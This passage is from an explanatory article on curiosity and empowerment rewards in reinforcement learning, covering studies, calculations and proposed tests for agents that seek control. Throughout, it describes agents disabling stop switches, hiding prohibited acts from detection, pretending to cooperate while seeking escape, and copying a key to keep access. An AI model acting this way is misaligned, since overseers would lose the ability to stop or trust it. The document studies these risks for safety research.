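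In the meantime, an agent that receives only positive bonuses followed by one large deduction may wrongly conclude that places near the end of an episode are bad. If being stopped triggered the deduction, an agent at this stage of training might also try to avoid being stopped. Subtracting the average bonus at each step, as Forbes and colleagues do in a second version, should reduce this effect. If being stopped cancelled the deduction instead, the agent would benefit from being stopped before it was applied.

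Their proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition, but the paper identifies empowerment as an exception. This doesn't invalidate the calculation for the hall, because it used exact empowerment. Exact empowerment depends only on the state and what the agent could do there, so it can serve as a potential in Ng's original formula. An estimate that depends on how the agent behaves doesn't have the same guarantee.

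A broader version, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), can subtract each bonus at the step when the agent receives it or at any later step, as long as it subtracts the full amount exactly once. Subtracting it immediately leaves no bonus, which is safe but doesn't help the agent explore.

Villalobos-Arias and his co-workers tested GRM in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games. They used three bonuses: one for rarely visited states, one for random behaviour (maximum entropy) and one for prediction error. They trained agents with each bonus, with and without GRM, and compared them with agents that had no bonus, using ten runs for each combination. The researchers then measured how differently the agents divided their time between squares. A divergence of 0 means the same pattern as an agent without a bonus, and 2 is the maximum. In each cell, the first figure is without GRM and the second is with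 it:

| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

GRM reduced the divergence in only five of the twelve comparisons. The average divergence was 0.59 without GRM and 0.60 with it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the best policies, because these agents had a limited amount of training. The agents without a bonus failed to learn properly in two of ten runs on two of these maps, and in some cases the agents that diverged from them behaved better.

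The effect on success was also mixed. On a larger map with a key and a door, only the agents with a bonus for rarely visited states learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six with it. On the map with two doors, agents with the same bonus succeeded in all ten runs without GRM but only seven with it. Ten runs are too few to show that GRM itself caused these differences, but the study gives designers good reason not to assume that an agent still in training already behaves as the theorem predicts.

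### A separate explorer

A designer can also give the bonus to one policy, which explores, and use another to do the task. A program records what happens during exploration, including the task rewards, and the second policy learns from this record without receiving the bonus. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains the two policies at the same time, while *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) trains the task policy after exploration. In the break-even calculation, the task policy's weight on the bonus is zero, so it has no reason to give up any task reward to disable the stop.

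*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) points out that this only works with a learning method that can use experience produced by a different policy. The record also has to include the situations that the task policy will face. If the explorer disables the stop early and spends the rest of its time in the hall without interruptions, the record will contain little about working under an overseer, so the task policy may perform badly when it has one. The record will also show how to disable the stop, which the task policy could use if doing so helped with its task.

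*Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that designers can use the exploration policy as the starting point for the task policy. This saves training time, but it can also bring the learning drive back, because the task policy may start with the exploration policy's habits and values. It would be safer to pass on only the records of the exploration, or a model of how the world works. The exploration policy itself still has the full drive, so it needs an environment where it can't do much damage.

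### Shorter horizons and narrower curiosity

Another option is to have the agent look ahead 100 steps for its task but only one step for its bonus, which raises the weight in the break-even table from 0.0067 to 0.67. A program can do this by estimating the two kinds of future reward separately, with a different discount factor for each. The MiniGrid agents already had separate estimates, though the researchers separated them for other reasons.

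Shortening the horizon works better for curiosity than for empowerment, because an empowerment agent gains from disabling the stop in the very next state. But in the observatory with ten dials, the discount factor for curiosity would have to be below about 0.38, and an agent that short-sighted would explore little beyond its immediate surroundings. With a discount factor of 0.3, a dial that yields 2 bits three steps later is worth only 0.054 bits now, so even a small penalty would keep the agent away.

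A designer can also limit which information earns a reward. If the bonus covered only the ten dials, the agent would earn nothing for studying how the overseer reacts, but until it had read all ten, it would still have a motive to disable a permanent stop. The program could also end the bonus as soon as the agent disables the stop. The agent could then expect 2 bits if it left the stop alone and none if it disabled it.

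Both limits require the program to recognise what is happening. A program can easily exclude a particular dial, but excluding information gained by letting people suffer is much harder. In a brain-like AGI, a designer couldn't just write "people in distress" into the reward function, because the agent has to learn that concept. A rule about the stop switch could also fail if the agent learned to disconnect the switch while making it look as if it still worked.

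### Penalising gains in ability

Instead of reducing the reward for having options, a designer can charge the agent for gaining them. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner helped to develop, gives the agent a list of N extra goals and estimates how well it could achieve each one. It then compares every action with doing nothing:

penalty = (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The usual version penalises losses of ability as well as gains, but a designer could penalise only the gains.

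Suppose the extra goals are to reach each of the other seven positions in the hall on the next step. While the stop works, the agent can reach any of them half the time. With the stop disabled, it can always reach them, so its ability rises by 0.5 on average. If λ = 4, the penalty is 2, and disabling the stop for one step of extra empowerment pays only when

1.5w > 1 + 2

The break-even weight has risen from 0.67 to 2. But the agent incurs the penalty only once, because after it has disabled the stop, the stop stays disabled even if the agent does nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the break-even weight is 0.02. To raise it to 0.67, the designer would have to set λ to 198.

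Such a large penalty would also discourage useful learning. In the workshop, practice raises the agent's success with the lever by 0.4. If moving the lever were the only goal on the list, and the program counted improvements in skill, the penalty for practising would be 1.6 units even with λ = 4, while the reward for improvement would be only 0.4. It might be better to penalize access to things such as keys, money or computing time, which the agent can gain without becoming more skilled. Even then, the agent might build another system or persuade someone to hold the access for it, and a penalty on its own abilities could miss that.

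Penalising only losses of empowerment would teach a robot to avoid being switched off, unless the designer made an exception for shutdown. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes penalising robots for entering states with low empowerment, to keep them out of situations from which they can't recover. The penalty would be high early in training and lower later. This could stop a robot arm from getting stuck, but being switched off also reduces empowerment to zero, so it would be penalised too. Rifel gives expected results, not measurements, so it is unclear how well the penalty would prevent even ordinary accidents.

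### Rewards that look inside the agent

A further weakness of penalties for disabling a stop is that they apply only when the program detects the act. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same, because a program can only penalise the lies it detects. Suppose w = 2 and disabling the stop brings one step of extra empowerment, so the agent gains 3 units and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. With a penalty of 10 if the program notices, disabling the stop still increases the agent's expected reward when the chance of being caught is below 20%. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but it would also give the agent a stronger reason to hide what it was doing.

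Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks such rewards will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. Curiosity is one of his examples of a reward that isn't behaviorist, because two agents can read the same dial in the same way and only the one that didn't already know the setting earns a reward. His example of the burning house shows that a reward can depend on something inside the agent and still be unsafe.

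Byrnes is interested in how rewards can respond to thoughts. He thinks human compassion works this way, because people can feel bad about someone's suffering even when that person is far away and nobody would blame them. A program might give the agent a negative reward for planning to disable the stop, before it acts. The program would have to recognise such a plan inside a neural network, and training might also teach the agent to form the plan in a way that the program couldn't recognise.

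Byrnes also proposes judging each plan partly by whether people would remain in control throughout. A plan to disable the agent's stop mechanism today and repair it next week would fail this test, even though people would be in control at the end. He presents this as a simplified idea and says that nobody yet knows the right reward function for a powerful agent of this kind.

### Agents that keep learning after deployment

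A brain-like AGI would probably continue learning while people used it, so it might have no final episode in which to cancel its bonuses. Ng's original form of shaping still works in endless tasks. A program could also take back each curiosity bonus after a fixed delay. For example, a penalty of 2.21 ten steps after a bonus of 2 would cancel it, after discounting, if the agent was still running. If the overseer permanently stopped the agent before the penalty arrived, the program would need to cancel any bonuses it had not yet taken back, or the agent would gain from being stopped.

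Fading out the bonus suits such an agent if it already knows how and when to look for information. Because the agent keeps learning, experience can correct some of the desires left over from the bonus, which couldn't happen with a fixed policy. If the agent later had to work in a completely unfamiliar field, the designer could have a separate explorer investigate in a restricted environment and share its records, rather than turn curiosity back on in the deployed agent. A short horizon for curiosity is a useful extra precaution while the bonus lasts. There is less reason to keep an empowerment bonus, because the motive it creates to disable a stop mechanism doesn't fade as the agent learns.

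Continued learning can also wear away good desires. An agent that has learned to respect the stop may find that ignoring it goes unpunished when nobody is watching. Byrnes suggests pausing changes to certain desires in certain situations. He thinks human compassion develops through contact with other people and doesn't fade just because they are absent. Similarly, a program could update the agent's attitude to the stop only when the overseer was present. But pausing updates would also make an agent that had learned the wrong attitude keep it for longer.

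## Rewarding the empowerment of people

A designer can also reward the agent for people's empowerment instead of its own. Suppose a person in the three-room world can reach two positions alone and eight while the agent holds a door open. Holding the door raises the person's empowerment from 1 bit to 3, and the agent receives those 3 bits as reward even though it has to stay at the door. The agent doesn't need to know where the person wants to go, because the open door gives them more options wherever that is.

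### Cannell's argument

Cannell makes the case for such agents in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argues that at least one of these statements must be true:

- Agents with different goals don't converge on seeking empowerment in realistic environments.
- An approximate empowerment reward isn't useful for AGI.
- An AGI won't learn models of itself and of others.
- The difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

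He rejects the first three, which leaves the last. He pictures both kinds of AGI predicting possible futures, locating an agent in each, and passing that agent's state to a module that estimates empowerment. The selfish AGI passes on its own state, while the altruistic one passes on other people's. He says most objections to the altruistic design would then apply equally to the selfish one.

One reader replied that all four statements could be false. The argument does have a gap, because an AGI might have an excellent model of people while its designer has no reliable way to connect the reward to the right part of that model. Cannell answers that a selfish AGI also has to locate itself in the futures it predicts. But locating itself is easier than locating other people, since it has a direct record of its own actions and has to infer everyone else's.

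Another reader doubted that an AGI would have a clear enough concept of empowerment. He said that he has the concept himself but doesn't know how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle.

### Early helpers

In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues built assistants that estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the results varied. One was a copilot for *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently. The copilot's reward combined the game's reward with the player's empowerment. At some weights on empowerment, the copilot steadied the craft and helped people land. When the weight was too high, it overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

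A critic of Cannell's essay took this as evidence that human empowerment isn't safe to maximise. Cannell blamed the settings and the shortness of the game. If the craft could run out of fuel and the crew had years of work to do on the surface, landing safely would preserve more options than hovering. That is probably right, but it makes the helper's behaviour depend on someone choosing a long enough horizon.

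Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues ran into the same problem in a grid world. They rewarded a helper for the number of states another agent, the leader, could reach. The helper opened a door for the leader, and with a long enough horizon it also moved aside so the leader could collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the leader from entering the tunnel, because the leader would have few moves available inside. But in a game of tag, helpers trained this way protected their leader better than helpers trained by direct supervision.

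In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues switched to effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between what a person actually does and what follows, without maximising over everything the person could do. A neural network can learn to estimate it from recorded behaviour, so the method scales better. But someone who always makes the same choice has no effective empowerment, however many options they have. A helper could therefore raise its reward by making people less predictable.

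### Leaving the choices to the user

These experiments mostly used grid worlds and simple games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a person types. Such assistants often start well but then write a function the user didn't want. The researchers trained their model to write only what was predictable and stop where the user had a real choice to make.

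The method needs nothing but finished programs. For each one, the training procedure picks a random point and asks a language model how probable each possible continuation of the text was. It keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ (probability of the whole continuation) < η

and trains the assistant to produce exactly that much. With η = 0.32, the whole continuation has to have a probability above about 80%. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to stop after the third piece.

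The link to empowerment runs through an inequality. The effective empowerment of the user's next piece of text can't exceed the uncertainty about what that piece will be:

I(next piece; later text) ≤ H(next piece)

Predictable text therefore gives the user little influence over the program, so they lose little by letting the assistant write it. The inequality doesn't imply that unpredictable text matters, since choosing between two equally good variable names can carry as many bits as choosing whether to delete a file.

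Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with a language model simulating the programmer. Their method raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on ordinary continuations. Gemma 3 both wrote the training programs and simulated the programmer, so the assistants may have learned patterns specific to that model. But the programmer also solved more problems with their method than with the baselines when Llama 3.3 simulated the programmer.

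Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| | Trained to stop at choices | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
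| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. 61% found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be chance in a group this size. The study doesn't show how much the empowerment method contributed, because people might prefer shorter and rarer suggestions. The researchers also used a much looser threshold here, η = 4, which allows a continuation if its probability is above 1 in 16. An assistant trained that way can make three 50/50 choices in a row for the user.

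The assistant's limits are reassuring on the question of control, because it can only propose text and the person decides whether to accept it. Ellis and colleagues note that someone could instead train an assistant to empower itself, which would produce a general power-seeking agent.

### People who are not the user

An assistant that empowers one person can take options away from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this bystander disempowerment. The paper compares the bystander's total effective empowerment over time with the trained assistant and with a reference assistant that acts at random. The bystander is disempowered if the total is lower with the trained assistant.

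Their theorem does little more than add up the bystander's gains and losses. Suppose some actions help the user but lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits each, and the trained assistant takes ten more of them than the reference does. If everything else it does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 1.5 bits, the bystander's net loss is at least 0.5 bits. The researchers couldn't tell from the theorem how often this would happen, so they measured it in small grids where a user and a bystander walked to their goals among boxes and walls.

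They trained one set of assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither reward mentioned the bystander. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
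| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal, and others built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. The assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user.

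Yang and colleagues think the empowerment maximisers froze the bystander less because they calculated the user's options on the assumption that the bystander moved at random. The maximisers had already allowed for its movements, so they gained little by preventing them. The low figure may also be partly due to the reference, an assistant that picks its actions at random. That assistant will sometimes freeze the bystander too, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to do better.

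One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. The researchers tested a reward that added the two with equal weight. Among 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also caused users to reach fewer of their own goals. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which is difficult on a busy street.

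Another weakness of adding bits together is that it can reward the assistant for leaving someone with no choice. If the assistant can raise the user from 8 options to 64 by reducing the bystander from 2 options to 1, the user gains 3 bits and the bystander loses 1, so the total rises by 2.

### Counting the goals people can reach

Another problem is that empowerment, as defined, can be high even when a person can't get what they want. One reader of Cannell's essay imagined an AI that sits a person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment would be enormous because every action would lead to a different future, but they couldn't bring about any future they wanted. In the hall, eight unlabelled buttons that each move the person to a different position would likewise give them 3 bits of empowerment they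 couldn't use.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that would catch this. It starts from a wide range of goals a person might have, without guessing which they actually have. For each goal g, the AI estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve it if they tried, given what they know and how often they make mistakes. The person's power is

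W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where ζ is a number above 1, so that reliable control counts for more than luck. The later examples use ζ = 2, as the researchers did in their own simulation. Someone who can choose any of eight positions with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as their empowerment. With the unlabelled buttons, they reach the position they want only one time in eight, and their power is log₂ (8 × 1/64) = −3 bits. Someone stuck in one place has 0 bits, so the measure rates being moved around unpredictably as worse than not moving at all.

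The two measures are mathematically related. If the person makes no mistakes, every possible outcome counts as a goal and ζ = 1, then W is never smaller than empowerment:

empowerment ≤ log₂ Σ (highest probability with which any action produces each outcome)

For a person at the practised lever, those highest probabilities are 1 for leaving it where it is and 0.9 for moving it. The right-hand side is therefore log₂ 1.9, or 0.93 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.76 bits. Heitzig and Potham say that Myers and colleagues showed something similar in 2024. The relation no longer holds once the measure allows for human error, as in the example of the buttons.

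An AI that maximised plain empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Under the goal-based measure, which allows for human error, extra options eventually do harm because people pick the wrong one more often. With one plausible setting for human reliability, the best menu has about six options, and the person picks the intended one about 60% of the time. The measure also gives the AI a reason to label its buttons, make them work as labelled, and ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible.

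In a proof of concept, Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a tiny grid world where one locked door separated one person from most of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and got out of the way, even though it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a formula of the same form from explicit requirements. One requirement is that power should add up across two unrelated situations, which leads to the logarithm. Another is that moving capability from a hard goal to an easier one should increase power, which makes ζ greater than 1. The derivation isn't purely deductive, since they say they chose the simplest formula that fits for discounting delayed goals.

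They combine different people's power in a way that protects those who have least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

Here the sum runs over people. With ξ = 1, no gain to somebody who already has at least one bit can make up for taking another person from one bit to none. In the bystander example, P falls from 0.68 to −0.02, so an AI maximising P would leave the bystander's last choice alone. The formula builds in the moral judgement that even a very large benefit to the user wouldn't justify removing that choice, and a designer has to be willing to defend it.

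### Spending options

People want options mostly so that they can use them, and using them often leaves people with fewer. Someone with $1,000 who could buy any of eight things has 3 bits of empowerment, and after buying one may have none. Byrnes makes this his main objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. An AGI that wanted people to end up as empowered as possible wouldn't want them to trade their power for friendship, beauty, fun or anything else they value. Worse, it would prefer people who didn't want to make that trade, and a powerful enough AGI could change people so that they didn't.

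Cannell hopes for two stages, in which the AGI first makes people powerful and they then use that power as they like. Byrnes replies that the AGI would anticipate the second stage and prevent it during the first. If it always wants people to be empowered later, they will never get to use their power.

Cannell answers Byrnes's objection by fixing a date for the goal. If designers built an AGI to maximise people's empowerment in 2048, its goal would not depend on what people did with that empowerment in 2049. Byrnes concedes that an AGI with this goal wouldn't have the specific problem he raised if the goal stayed stable.

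The concession is narrow, because the AGI would still object to a large purchase in December 2047 and would still gain by making people thriftier before the deadline. It would also have no reason to help anyone afterwards. Cannell therefore suggests replacing the single date with a continuous schedule, in which the AGI learns from people how much they discount the future and what they enjoy in the short term.

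The AGI's advice can depend on the discount schedule. Suppose a good meal is worth 1 unit of enjoyment but reduces the diner's options by 0.02 bits at every later step, and the AGI values each bit at 1 unit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lost options add up to about 2 bits, so the AGI would advise against the meal. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to about 0.2 bits, so it would recommend the restaurant. People differ in their patience, and the same person can be patient about a pension and impatient about dinner, so the AGI would have to fit the discount factor to both the person and the decision.

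The schedule also makes the proposal lose some of its appeal, because the AGI now needs a model of what people want. Cannell accepts this for the short term, which is why his title includes "almost", and thinks that short-term wants are much easier to learn than long-term values. Byrnes suspects that once a designer finds the right things to add, the empowerment part will be unnecessary or even harmful. An AGI that wanted people to flourish would empower them anyway whenever that helped.

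Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about what would happen to people's values in the long run. Byrnes imagines a system of automatic contracts that manages cooperation better than trust does. An AGI maximising people's power might install it and remove their capacity for friendship because it was no longer useful. Cannell thinks a conservative definition of the people to be empowered would rule this out, since an AGI allowed to redefine them could satisfy any goal by changing them. He is right that every proposal needs such a limit. But much of the protection for what people value would then depend on that limit, which nobody has written down.

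### Whether the agent's own drive for control returns

An agent rewarded when people have more options still benefits from having more itself, because more keys, money and computing power let it help more. Cannell agrees that altruistic agents would seek power for themselves at first, and expects their plans to look so much like those of selfish agents that people would struggle to tell them apart. The agent's desire for control is instrumental, but it can still lead the agent to resist being stopped.

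How strongly it resists depends on who holds the switch and what stopping the agent costs people. Return to the person who can reach two positions alone and eight while the agent holds the door. Give that person a switch that stops the agent. Being able to use it doubles the outcomes they can bring about, from eight to sixteen, so the switch is worth 1 bit per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent weighs that bit against what it expects the person to lose by using the switch:

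| If the person uses the switch, the agent | Bits the person then loses | Agent leaves the switch alone if the person uses it on fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for one step | 1.98 | 51% of steps |
| Stops for good | 198 | 0.5% of steps |

Heitzig and Potham reach a similar conclusion about their own measure. They expect the AI generally to leave a pause button working, but to disable a button that would destroy it unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to press that button. An AI that considered itself very helpful might disable the pause button too. If the switch belonged to an overseer whose options didn't count towards the reward, the switch would add nothing to the reward, and the agent would have a reason to disable it however rarely the overseer used it.

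If the agent gives the person a key to the door, the person can reach all eight positions whether or not the agent is running. A permanent stop then takes away none of their options, so the agent has no reason to interfere with the switch. A designer can encourage this kind of help by rewarding the agent only for options that people would keep if it stopped working. Heitzig and Potham similarly suggest making the AI plan as though it might at any time start acting at random, or even against people's power. It would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it.

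Some forms of help would still give the agent more power than they give people. Heitzig and Potham mention an AI that does research and shares all its results, some of which only the AI can understand and use. A reward based only on people's options wouldn't reflect the growing gap in power, so the designer would need to limit the agent's resources separately.

The agent's early training is a more direct route back to a desire for control. In a reply to a comment on his essay, Cannell says that an altruistic AGI will probably need a reward for its own empowerment to start learning. The agent would then be rewarded for control itself, and could keep wanting it after the designer removed the reward. But the essay mentions starting with human training data instead, and Byrnes thinks a curious learner wouldn't need an empowerment reward. A designer who wants an altruistic agent has good reason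 to try human data or curiosity first.

Cannell sees little need for people to be able to correct an agent rewarded for empowering them, because correction is useful only if the agent starts with the wrong goal. But if altruistic and selfish agents behave alike at first, people can't confirm from an agent's early behaviour that it started with the right goal. They would need to keep a working way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its own estimate of how much it helps them.

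## Testing an agent for a desire for control

An agent that heads for the hall may want options for their own sake, or may only have learned that options tend to be useful. To find out which, an experimenter has to create situations where the two explanations predict different behaviour. An agent that desires control gives up other things to gain it, or resists losing it, even when control serves no other goal. That criterion suggests four tests.

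The predictions below are calculations for the three-room world, not experimental results. All four agents earn the same task reward and already know the hall. The curious agent also gets a bonus for information gain, the competence-seeking agent for improving at the lever, and the empowerment-seeking agent for exact empowerment, with a weight of 0.1.

| Test | Curious | Competence-seeking | Empowerment-seeking | Purely task-driven |
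|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Charge a rising toll for the route with more options | Won't pay | Won't pay | Pays up to 2 units | Won't pay |
| 2. Offer options after the task is over | Won't pay | Won't pay | Pays up to 0.14 units | Won't pay |
| 3. Ask for a key back before and after the agent has learned everything | Guards it only before | Guards it only before | Guards it both times | Hands it over |
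| 4. Offer the hall with a brake or the cupboard without one | No preference | No preference | Takes the hall | No preference |

Researchers have run versions of the first test with people. The other three were invented for this example, and none of the studies described here used them in this form.

### A toll on the hall

In the first test, the agent has to deliver a parcel and can go through the hall or a side room. Either way, it spends ten steps inside and receives 10 units of task reward. On each step it could reach eight positions in the hall but only two in the side room, so its empowerment is 3 bits in the hall and 1 bit in the side room. The experimenter adds a penalty for using the hall and raises it until the agent switches to the side room.

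Over ten steps, the hall offers 20 extra bits. With a weight of 0.1, they are worth 2 units, so the empowerment-seeking agent accepts any penalty below that to enter the hall. An experimenter who didn't know the weight could calculate it from the penalty at which the agent switched. The other three agents switch as soon as there is any penalty. When there is none, they may still choose the hall out of habit, so the experimenter should keep swapping which door leads to it.

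The most an agent will give up for the hall doesn't show why it values the hall, but changing the hall's size can help reveal the reason. With sixteen positions, the hall offers 3 extra bits per step, and the empowerment-seeking agent's limit rises by half, from 2 units to 3. If an agent valued positions for their usefulness across many possible goals, which is what POWER measures, its limit would rise by only about a quarter.

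*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test with people. Participants could choose between two pictures themselves or accept a picture that the computer always selected. Each picture had a fixed chance of earning money. When the best picture in the pair paid as often as the computer's, 58 participants chose for themselves 64% of the time.

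In a second experiment, with 36 new participants, the best picture in the free option paid 75% of the time. The researchers then made the computer's picture pay more often:

| Computer's picture pays | Participants choose for themselves |
|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 68% of trials |
| 85% of the time | 49% of trials |
| 95% of the time | 39% of trials |

Munuera and colleagues estimated that the average participant would be indifferent when the computer's picture gave a reward 88% of the time. People were therefore willing to give up about 13 percentage points in their chance of a reward to keep the choice. Curiosity doesn't explain this well, because it should fade as people learn how often each picture gives a reward, and the preference stayed steady when the rewards were equal. But habit could still explain it, as it could in the earlier experiments on choice.

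Mistry and Liljeholm's *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (2016) used a design even closer to the three rooms. Twenty-four students chose between "rooms", each with two slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. In some rooms, both machines had the same chances of producing each colour, so it made no difference which one a student played. In others, one machine gave a blue token 70% of the time, the other gave a red token 70% of the time, and both gave a green token otherwise. A student's empowerment over the colour is 0 bits in the first kind of room and 0.7 bits in the second.

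The students preferred rooms with control when both kinds paid the same. When the room without control had an expected value of $2.30 and the room with control $1.95, they showed no clear preference. The money was imaginary, so it is harder to say how much real money they would have given up.

Rooms with control also produced a greater variety of colours, which people might enjoy for its own sake. A second experiment therefore included rooms where a computer alternated between the machines, giving variety without control. Mistry and Liljeholm concluded that control may have intrinsic value. An experimenter could add a similar condition to the parcel test by having a machine move the agent to a random position in the hall on each step. An agent that liked variety might still pay the toll, but one that wanted empowerment wouldn't.

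The students using the slot machines may also have preferred control because it could earn them more money, since the value of the tokens sometimes changed after they had committed to a room. Suppose blue and red tokens are each independently worth $1 or $3 with equal probability, and the player learns the values only after choosing a room. A room that gives only blue tokens is worth $2 per play on average, while a room that lets the player pick either colour is worth $2.50. Someone who cared only about money would pay up to 50 cents more per play for the second room. *Substance use and the value of control* describes a later version in which the experimenters told participants beforehand that the values would change unpredictably, which gave them a good financial reason to prefer control.

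### Options that come too late to use

The second test removes that reason by offering options when the agent can no longer use them. In the simplest version, the agent finishes its delivery either in the hall or in the cupboard with three positions, and the episode ends immediately, so the hall can't be useful for a later errand.

This version of the test could miss a desire for control. If the agent's model includes the end of the episode, it predicts that the agent will have no moves left in either place. The agent's empowerment is then 0 bits in both, and it has no reason to give anything up for the hall. An agent whose model leaves out the time limit would still score the hall at 3 bits, so the result would depend on a programming detail.

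A better test would give the agent one more move after the last task reward. The move works normally but can't affect any reward for the task, and the agent knows this. The agent can finish in the hall for 9.9 units or in the cupboard for 10. The empowerment-seeking agent chooses the hall, because 1.42 extra bits of empowerment with a weight of 0.1 are worth about 0.14 units, more than the 0.1 it gives up. The other three agents choose the cupboard.

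A real agent may not believe that nothing will follow the end of an episode, just as someone leaving a job might keep a useful phone number in case they need it later. The experimenter therefore has to let the agent go through many complete episodes first, so that it can learn that nothing carries over from one to the next.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In the third test, the agent has a key to a building that contains the ten dials, the lever and the hall. Without the key, it can get into only the cupboard. The overseer offers the agent some task reward to give the key back, once at the start and again after the agent has read every dial and mastered the lever.

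At the start, the key gives the curious agent access to 20 bits of information and gives the competence-seeking agent the chance to improve its success rate by 0.4. After learning, the key is worth nothing to either of them. To the empowerment-seeking agent, it is worth 1.42 bits per step both before and after learning. The experimenter should therefore compare what the agent demands in exchange for the key at these two times. They would learn little from a single refusal at the start, when all three agents value the key.

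This comparison works only for learning rewards that run out. An agent rewarded for each successful pull of the lever would guard the key indefinitely without wanting control for its own sake. So would an agent rewarded for surprise, if the building had a television showing random static. Even an agent rewarded for information gain might keep the key if it expected someone to install new dials.

The agent could also keep its access without refusing openly, for example by copying the key before handing it over. The experimenter should check for copies and run this part in a simulation where an extra key does no harm.

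### A brake or a cupboard

After three tests of how much an agent wants options, the fourth tests whether it objects to direction. The agent again chooses between the hall with a brake and the cupboard without one. If it took the cupboard, it would give up 0.42 bits per step for its independence.

The agent might still choose the cupboard for some other reason, such as expecting the overseer to use the brake more often in future. To check this, the experimenter can offer two identical halls with identical brakes, one operated by a person and the other by a recording of that person's earlier decisions. The agent has the same options in both halls, so an empowerment-seeking agent has no reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other. If an agent gave something up to get the recording, knowing that it would be stopped just as often and at equally inconvenient moments, it would show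 that it objects to being directed by a person.

An agent that preferred the live overseer would be harder to interpret. It might want company, accept direction willingly, or be curious and find the person more informative than the recording.

### Estimating the empowerment of language models

Language models don't come with a known weight on empowerment, and nobody can list all the states that a website could be in. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA that estimates an agent's influence from records of what it read and did. It measures effective empowerment, which depends on the actions the agent actually takes. For each action, the quantity to average is

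log₂ [ P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state) ]

The later state comes a random number of steps afterwards, with smaller numbers more likely than larger ones. The ratio is above 1 when knowing the action makes that later state easier to predict.

A program that counted states would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different states, though they describe the same place. EELMA instead converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. It then trains networks to distinguish what really happened later from outcomes taken from other runs, once with the action provided and once without it. The difference between the two scores is the estimate.

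The researchers first tried EELMA on small grids and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate the true empowerment. The estimates followed the true values closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Removing the instruction to reason in writing before acting lowered the agents' empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

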